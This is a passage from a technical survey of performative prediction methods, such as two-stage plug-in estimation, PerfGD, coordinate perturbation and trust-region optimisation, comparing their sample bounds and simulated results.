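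So if m is comparable to d, the two-stage algorithm needs about d/Δ samples. The table compares the rates for d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| Method | Condition | Rate | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Location family, PR strongly convex | d/Δ | 1,000 |
| Derivative-free | PR strongly convex and quadratic | d²/Δ | 10,000 |
| Derivative-free | PR strongly convex and smooth | d²/Δ² | 1,000,000 |

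Miller and colleagues compare the first and last rows, which differ by a factor of a thousand. But the performative risk is quadratic with squared loss and a location family, so it is fairer to compare the two-stage algorithm with the middle row, which it still outperforms by a factor of ten.

Its theorem also assumes that the base data have light tails and that the loss is smooth in the data and parameters together. The rate omits constants that, in the proof, grow with the sixth power of the size of μ, so the guarantee is weak for very strong responses. The bound also contains a term 1/(qn), where q is the allowed probability of failure. For 99% confidence this term is 100/n, which is larger than (d + m)/n when d = m = 10.

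As written, the first stage deploys a new model for every data point. The linear structure would allow far fewer deployments, since the base data and the mean responses to d linearly independent models determine μ. With ten parameters, 11 deployments with many samples each could be enough. But those deployments affect real people. In the shop, deploying θ = 0 means giving the goods away, and a bank that deploys random models grants and refuses loans at random.

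With simulation, the learner can also pursue goals that have no effect on retraining. For example, a lender might add a term to the loss that penalises a high default rate in the population. This term depends on the data but not directly on θ, so it adds nothing to the direct gradient and leaves the stable models unchanged. It does change the optimal model. PR stays convex under the location-scale theorem if the penalty is convex in the data.

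### Tests with a linear response

Miller and colleagues compared the two-stage algorithm with Flaxman and colleagues' method and with greedy and lazy deploy, running each 50 times. The first test was a linear regression with 20 parameters. Features x had mean zero, and outcomes followed

y = b·x + μ·θ + noise,

where μ was a random vector of length ε. The prediction was θ·x and the loss was half the squared error, so PR was convex for every μ.

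At ε = 0.01, greedy and lazy deploy came close to minimising the performative risk. At ε = 100, these two methods made no progress, while the two-stage algorithm converged after few samples, much as it had at ε = 0.01. The derivative-free method also did better than greedy and lazy deploy at ε = 100, but it was considerably slower than at ε = 0.01.

Retraining failed because the shift μ·θ is the same for everyone and the features average zero, which makes the shift uncorrelated with the features. Exact retraining therefore returns θ = b whatever the value of μ. That model's risk is half the noise variance plus (μ·b)²/2, and at ε = 100 the second term averages 5,000 over the random draws. The optimal model's risk averages at most about 0.01. The two-stage algorithm still works because the error in μ̂ depends on the noise and not on the size of μ, so a strong response is as easy to measure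 as a weak one.

The second test used the credit simulator, with 11 parameters. At ε = 0.0001, which is below γ/(2β), the two-stage and derivative-free methods reached clearly higher accuracy than greedy and lazy deploy. The two-stage algorithm needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million.

Greedy and lazy deploy had low accuracy in Miller and colleagues' experiments, more likely because they had not yet reached the stable model than because stable models have much higher risk than optimal ones. Miller and colleagues take the result as further evidence for the second explanation, but their settings make it doubtful. The stable model's risk can exceed the optimal model's by at most Lε‖θ_PS − θ_PO‖. They restricted ‖θ‖ to 10, which makes L at most 10 for the logistic loss, and their penalty gives γ ≈ 0.002. The two models are then at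 most about 1 apart, and their risks differ by at most about 0.001.

At ε = 100, no convexity guarantee applies, because the logistic loss isn't strongly convex in the features. The two-stage algorithm lost only a little accuracy. Greedy and lazy deploy stopped improving after about 10,000 samples, and the derivative-free method never reached a useful accuracy despite extensive tuning.

The two-stage algorithm performed well in both tests, but it had a large advantage because the simulated populations responded linearly, exactly as the algorithm assumes.

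### When the response model is wrong

Real people are unlikely to respond so neatly, so Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study how much a wrong response model increases the performative risk. They generalise the two-stage idea by letting the learner choose a distribution atlas, a family of candidate distribution maps D_a indexed by a parameter a. Location families are one such atlas, with a = μ. Another describes people who change their features when the gain outweighs the effort, where a determines how much effort a change takes. The learner deploys random models, fits â to the resulting data, and minimises the simulated risk PR_â.

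Let a* be the value that the fit would approach with unlimited data. Two errors separate the simulated risk from the true one:

- Misspecification error is the largest gap between PR_a* and PR over all θ. It remains however much data the learner collects.
- Statistical error is the largest gap between PR_â and PR_a*. It comes from having only n samples.

The simulated risk is nowhere further from the true risk than the sum of these errors. The chosen model may therefore look better than it is by that amount, and the optimal model may look worse than it is by the same amount, so

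PR(θ̂) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 2(misspecification error + statistical error).

For well-behaved fitting problems, the statistical error falls as √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of parameters in a. This rate is slower than Miller and colleagues' 1/n, but it doesn't require the performative risk to be convex. Non-convexity makes the offline minimisation harder, which requires more computation but no more data.

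Lin and Zrnic illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose heads (z = 1) has probability 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², the loss is (z − θ)², and the learner omits the quadratic term and fits 0.5 + aθ. If θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the fitted a approaches a* = 0.275. The learner then chooses θ = 0.81, where the risk is 0.205, compared with 0.200 at the optimum, θ = 1. The misspecification error is 0.025, so the bound on the excess risk is 0.05, about ten times the actual excess.

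A wrong model does better than a model-free search as long as its remaining error is smaller than the error the search can reach with the same data. Suppose d = 10 and the wrong model leaves an excess risk of 0.1 however many samples the learner collects. Without convexity, Lin and Zrnic compare against a bandit algorithm (a systematic trial-and-error search) whose error falls like n^(−1/(d+1)). Ignoring constants, that error is still 0.28 after a million samples and reaches 0.1 only after 100 billion. If PR is strongly convex and smooth, a derivative-free method has an error of about d/√n, which reaches 0.1 after 10,000 samples. The case for a rough response model is therefore much stronger when PR may not be convex.

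Their simulations followed this pattern. In one, the true response had a quadratic term that the fitted linear model lacked. The plug-in method's excess risk fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value when the missing term was larger. In another, the learner assumed that the cost of changing features grew with the square of the change. The plug-in method reached the optimum when the true exponent was 2 but settled at a suboptimal model when it was 2.5 or 3. The derivative-free method improved slowly in both simulations.

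These errors were fairly mild, but worse ones can leave the two-stage method further from a stationary point than it began. This happened in tests by Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, when two groups responded in opposite directions.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) allows for errors in the fitted distribution map by minimising the worst-case risk over all maps within a chosen distance of it. If the true map lies within that distance, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true risk. When the data are normal and the loss is θz, the method is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to |θ|, which favours models closer to zero. In the paper's experiments, the method did about as well as the ordinary plug-in method when the fitted map was nearly right, and could do much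 better when the map was further off. The learner must choose the distance, and the upper bound is no longer guaranteed if the distance is too small.

Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, derived the large-sample distribution of the plug-in model, which can be used to compute confidence intervals. These intervals are for the optimum under a*, the best-fitting response model. They measure only statistical error, so they can be narrow even when this optimum differs from the true one.

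The learner can partly check the response model with one more deployment, by deploying θ̂ and comparing the measured loss with the simulated one. A large difference shows that the response model is wrong near θ̂. A small difference is weaker evidence that the response model is right, because it may still mispredict the population's response to models far from θ̂, including the optimal one. In the coin example, the simulated loss at 0.81 is 0.208 and the true loss is 0.205, so the check would reveal little error, even though the best prediction is 1.

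## Estimating the full gradient from successive deployments

A response model that covers all of Θ can be wrong far from the models the learner deployed to fit it. A gradient step requires knowing only how the data change when θ moves slightly from its current value. Izzo and colleagues' performative gradient descent (PerfGD) estimates this local change from the deployments the descent makes anyway.

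The learner assumes that the data have a density p(z; f(θ)). The formula for p is known, but the function f, which gives the distribution's parameters when θ is in use, is not. For example, the data may be normal with a fixed variance and an unknown mean f(θ). The response gradient is then

E[ℓ(z; θ) (df/dθ)ᵀ ∇_f log p(z; f(θ))], where z ~ D(θ).

One sample from D(θ) is enough to estimate everything here except df/dθ. PerfGD gets that from earlier deployments:

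1. For the first H deployments, the learner follows the direct gradient alone, as in repeated gradient descent, and records each model together with an estimate of f from its data.
2. At each later model θₜ, the learner estimates fₜ from a new sample. The differences θₜ₋ᵢ − θₜ for the last H models become the columns of a matrix X, and the differences fₜ₋ᵢ − fₜ become the columns of a matrix F.
3. The estimate of df/dθ is FX†, where X† is the pseudoinverse of X. This is the least-squares fit of a linear map from changes in the model to changes in f.
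4. The learner adds the estimated response gradient to the direct gradient and takes a step.

H should be at least the number of parameters d, or the fit has too few equations.

In the shop example, suppose the seller starts at a price of 7.5, where mean demand is 2.5. The direct gradient is −2.5, so a step of size 0.2 raises the price to 8, where mean demand is 2. The estimated slope of demand is (2.5 − 2)/(7.5 − 8) = −1. For normal demand with variance 1, ∇_f log p is z − f, so the response gradient at 8 is

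E[−8z · (−1) · (z − 2)] = 8 Var(z) = 8.

Adding the direct gradient of −2 gives a full gradient of 6, and the next price is 8 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. The prices then fall to 6.08, 5.65 and so on towards the optimum of 5.

These figures assume exact means. If each measured mean can be off by 0.1, the slope between prices 0.5 apart can be off by 0.4. Between prices 0.05 apart, it can be off by 4, enough to reverse its sign. Steps shorten as the gradient shrinks, so the estimate of df/dθ gets worse near the solution. Longer steps reduce this noise but add error when f is curved.

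### What the convergence theorem covers

Izzo and colleagues present PerfGD in their abstract as the first algorithm that provably converges to the optimal model, but their Theorem 2 covers only a model with one parameter, one-dimensional normal data with a fixed variance, and a slope estimated from a single previous step. The loss must be bounded, and PR must be convex. The estimated gradient must also stay above some minimum size until the algorithm stops, which keeps successive models far enough apart to measure a slope.

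Under these conditions, at least one of the deployed models is an approximate stationary point. Because PR is convex, a model with a small enough gradient is nearly optimal when Θ is bounded. But if the estimates of f are off by up to e, the bound on the gradient levels off at order e^(1/5). Guaranteeing a gradient of at most 0.1 therefore requires e to be about 0.00001, which takes roughly 10 billion samples per deployment, ignoring constants. An appendix allows longer histories and random errors, but still in one dimension. The theorem does not cover even the shop example, because −θz is unbounded when demand is normally distributed.

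The evidence for PerfGD in higher dimensions is thus mainly experimental, and the experiments all used simulated data. In a pricing test with five goods, PerfGD first followed repeated gradient descent, then turned back and reached the optimal prices. In a spam-filter test, spammers shifted a feature of their emails in proportion to the filter's weight on it, while other senders didn't change their emails. PerfGD's loss was about 9% lower than repeated gradient descent's, and exact retraining oscillated between two worse models.

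In a simulated linear regression whose true slope depended on the deployed model, PerfGD's loss was less than a tenth of either retraining method's. This test used a modified version of PerfGD that estimates how the slope responds to the deployed model, because a learner with continuous features rarely sees two outcomes for the same feature value. The gain was so large because the stable model was very far from the optimal one in this simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how much PerfGD would gain on other problems.

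### When past deployments contain too little information

PerfGD can only learn about directions in which its earlier models differ. Hamaguchi and colleagues constructed a problem in which this is fatal. The model is θ = (x, y), with both numbers between −1 and 1. The data have mean x + 0.5y + x² and almost no noise, and the loss is z + y²/2. Therefore

PR(θ) = x + 0.5y + x² + y²/2.

The direct gradient is (0, y) and the response gradient is (1 + 2x, 0.5). At (0, 0) the direct gradient is zero, so the first H steps don't move the model. X and its pseudoinverse are then zero, so PerfGD estimates a response gradient of zero and stays at (0, 0), although the true gradient there is (1, 0.5). PR is 0 at this point and −0.375 at the optimum, (−0.5, −0.5).

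Starting elsewhere may not help. From (0, 0.5), the first steps change only y, so the history contains no information about x. The pseudoinverse sets the missing derivative to zero, and x never moves. PerfGD ends at (0, −0.5), where PR is −0.125.

Hamaguchi and colleagues' remedy is to deploy small perturbations on purpose. At each step, the learner deploys θ and also θ + reᵢ and θ − reᵢ for every coordinate i, where eᵢ is the unit vector in that coordinate and r is a small radius. The i-th column of df/dθ is then approximately

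(f(θ + reᵢ) − f(θ − reᵢ)) / 2r.

The rest of the step is much the same as in PerfGD. The method still needs a known family of distributions, but the family can be Poisson, Bernoulli or log-normal as well as normal, and the performative risk need not be convex.

With b samples per deployment, each step takes 2d + 1 deployments and (2d + 1)b samples. The two-sided difference has a bias of order r² and noise of order 1/(r√b). Setting r = b^(−1/6) balances them and gives a squared gradient error of order d/b^(2/3). To reduce that error to Δ², b must be about d^1.5/Δ³. About 1/Δ² steps are enough to reach a gradient of size Δ, so the total is of order d^2.5/Δ⁵ samples.

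A second version perturbs θ in random directions and lowers the bound to d²/Δ⁵, but it uses very many directions with few samples each. At d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the formulas give around 200,000 deployments per step, ignoring constants, compared with 21 for the coordinate version. A variant of the coordinate version keeps the old estimate of df/dθ and refreshes one column at a time, so most steps need only one deployment. Hamaguchi and colleagues have no convergence proof for this variant.

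They compared these methods on four simulated problems. When the response was linear, the plug-in method learned it almost perfectly and converged fastest, followed by the variant that refreshes one column at a time. On the problem above, exact retraining, repeated gradient descent and PerfGD all stayed near their starting point. The plug-in method made progress, then stalled because it fitted a linear response to a quadratic one. Both coordinate methods and a derivative-free method came close to the optimum. In the other two problems, pricing and logistic classification, the coordinate methods quickly approached the best known models. The coordinate methods are less suited to populations that barely react, because a small perturbation then changes the data by less than the sampling noise.

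### Populations that react gradually

So far the data have switched to D(θ) as soon as the learner deploys θ. Drivers, however, may take weeks to notice a new parking price. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, model the delay with the recursion

pₜ₊₁ = λpₜ + (1 − λ)D(θₜ),

where pₜ is the data distribution in period t and λ is between 0 and 1. One interpretation is that a share 1 − λ of the population becomes aware of the current model in each period. If the learner keeps θ in use for n periods, the distribution becomes λⁿp + (1 − λⁿ)D(θ), where p is the distribution at the start.

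Their algorithms therefore hold each model until λⁿ is small compared with the sampling noise, and only then update it. This wait grows with the logarithm of the target accuracy, so it adds only a logarithmic factor to the usual rates. When PR is strongly convex, the derivative-free version takes about d²/Δ² periods, where Δ here is the expected squared distance to the optimal model. A version that uses gradients takes about 1/Δ periods, but it requires a location family whose response matrix μ the learner already knows.

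Ray and colleagues tested both versions on a simulator based on SFpark, a San Francisco trial of parking prices that respond to demand. The city wanted 60–80% of spaces occupied and adjusted hourly rates by 25 or 50 cents about every eight weeks. The simulated learner aimed for 70%. For one block of Beach Street in the early afternoon, the fitted μ was −0.157, so a one-dollar increase eventually lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points. The fitted λ was 0.959 per week, so only about 28% of the effect of a price change appears within eight weeks, and it takes about a year for 90% to appear.

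In the simulation, both algorithms approached the target with eight-week price periods and charged less than SFpark had. The derivative-free version did better with shorter periods, since it needs many updates to average out its random search directions. On a block of Hawthorne Street, neither the algorithms nor SFpark did well, and the fitted occupancy rose with the price. The fit was a line between the prices and occupancies at the start and end of the trial, so other changes in the city may have distorted it. The results show that the algorithms work if the fitted response is right, but not that they would have improved parking.

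Waiting for the distribution to settle after each deployment is slow, so Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) extended PerfGD to avoid the wait in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*. Their algorithm estimates how the next distribution depends on both the model and the previous distribution, then calculates the long-run effect. Suppose mean demand in the shop follows fₜ = 0.8fₜ₋₁ + 0.2(10 − θₜ). A price increase of 1 lowers demand by 0.2 at once, and 80% of any change carries over to the next period. The long-run slope is therefore −0.2/(1 − 0.8) = −1, which the seller can calculate without waiting for demand to settle. The algorithm also adds random noise to each step so that the history covers every direction, an earlier way to deal with uninformative histories.

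Liu, Li and Wai (2024), in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*, assume neither a distribution family nor convexity. Each data point may depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed model. Their method uses the samples that arrive during the wait instead of discarding them, and gives more weight to later ones. It is "two-timescale" because the step size shrinks faster than the perturbation radius, which controls the growing noise of the gradient estimates. If the loss is bounded, the method reaches a gradient of size Δ with about d²/Δ⁶ samples.

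### Testing each step before accepting it

The trust-region method of Du and colleagues also needs no distribution family, and it checks its own gradient estimates. It splits PR, as before, into learning (doing well on the current data) and steering (changing the data). For a step s from the current model θ, the learning term is R(θ + s, θ), which the learner can compute from the current data. Only the steering term requires new deployments. For small steps, it is approximately g·s, where g is the response gradient.

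To estimate the i-th component of g, the learner deploys θ + reᵢ, measures the loss of the current model θ on the resulting data, subtracts θ's loss on the current data, and divides by r. A derivative-free method would measure the loss of the perturbed model instead, so it would also use samples to estimate the direct gradient.

The learner then finds the step with the lowest predicted risk within a certain radius, deploys the resulting trial model and compares the measured drop in risk with the predicted drop. If the measured drop is a large enough fraction of the predicted one (20% in the experiments), the learner accepts the step and usually doubles the radius. Otherwise it returns to the old model and halves the radius. Each iteration takes d + 2 deployments.

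Suppose the seller charges 8 and the radius is 1. Deploying a price of 8.5 reduces mean demand to 1.5. At that demand, a price of 8 would have earned 12 instead of 16, so the response gradient is 4/0.5 = 8. The predicted loss after a step s is −2(8 + s) + 8s = −16 + 6s, and the best allowed step is −1, with a predicted gain of 6. The actual gain at a price of 7 is 5, so the seller accepts the step and doubles the radius to 2. From 7, the next step reaches the optimal price of 5, with a predicted gain of 8 and an actual gain of 4. If the radius had been 4, the seller would have tried a price of 3 and rejected it, because it earns no more than 7 does.

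Du and colleagues tested the method on credit data and on Californian census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used real people's data but simulated their responses. In the first setting, everyone's features shifted by the same linear rule. In the second, two groups shifted in opposite directions, and in the third, they did so nonlinearly. Du and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples and measured success by the size of the gradient of PR.

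With the common linear response, PerfGD and the two-stage method reached smaller gradients than the trust-region method on both datasets. In the other two settings, the trust-region method reached the smallest gradients, while the methods with a response model stalled or got worse, probably because a single shift fitted to both groups averages their responses, and opposite responses partly cancel.

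Du and colleagues also varied the share of people who followed a second linear rule. The trust-region method ended with a gradient of around 0.01 at every share. PerfGD and the two-stage method did well when nearly everyone followed the same rule but often failed at intermediate shares. Hamaguchi and colleagues' method was more stable than these two but needed more samples than the trust-region method.

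These tests support using the trust-region method when a population contains groups that react differently. But a smaller gradient doesn't guarantee a lower risk when PR isn't convex. Methods with the same sample budget may also use different numbers of deployments, and rejecting a trial model doesn't undo its effects on the people who encountered it.

### Comparing the sample bounds

When the performative risk is non-convex, the trust-region method finds a point with a gradient of size Δ in about 1/Δ² iterations with high probability. Each iteration needs about d³/Δ⁴ samples, for a total of about d³/Δ⁶. Hamaguchi and colleagues' bound of d^2.5/Δ⁵ is lower but assumes the distribution family is known.

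That assumption probably doesn't explain the smaller exponent of Δ. The trust-region method uses one-sided differences, which have a bias of order r instead of r² and need about 1/Δ⁴ samples per deployment. Its acceptance test needs about as many, because it must detect changes in risk of order Δ². Hamaguchi and colleagues also list a derivative-free method that matches their bounds without using a distribution family. Knowing the family may still help in practice, but their theory does not show that it improves the rate.

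Liu and colleagues' bound, as stated, omits its dependence on G, the largest possible loss. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Hikima and Takeda, 2024) gives the bound with G included as G⁶d²/Δ⁶, and proposes methods whose bound, d^4.5/Δ⁶, does not depend on G. One of these methods subtracts an estimate of the current risk from each measured loss before forming the one-point gradient estimate. If the seller knows the mean losses exactly, this changes the two possible estimates in the shop at a price of 8 with r = 0.1 from −153.9 and 165.9 to 6.1 and 5.9.

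The table ignores constants and uses d = 10 and Δ = 0.1.

| Method | Known distribution family? | Bound on total samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamaguchi and colleagues, coordinate version | Yes | d^2.5/Δ⁵ | 32 million |
| Liu and colleagues | No | G⁶d²/Δ⁶ | 100 million if G = 1 |
| Du and colleagues | No | d³/Δ⁶ | 1 billion |
| Hikima and Takeda | No | d^4.5/Δ⁶ | 32 billion |

If G is 10 instead of 1, the second figure rises a millionfold. The methods also rank differently if deployments are the scarce resource. The coordinate and trust-region methods need about d/Δ² deployments, or 1,000 in this example, whereas Liu and colleagues deploy a new model for every sample. The learner could need far fewer samples and deployments if people react to only a few quantities, such as a credit score, because it could then estimate the response to those quantities instead of to every parameter.

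The table omits PerfGD because the published figures for it differ so much. Du and colleagues derive a total of about 1/Δ¹⁴ samples from its one-dimensional theorem. Hamaguchi and colleagues give d^1.5/Δ⁴ under stronger conditions and note that the method may fail without them.

None of these bounds can be compared with the two-stage method's d/Δ, which requires PR to be strongly convex and uses Δ for the excess risk over the optimal model. In the bounds above, Δ is the size of a gradient, which can be zero even at the worst model, as in the earlier example with PR(θ) = −0.25θ².
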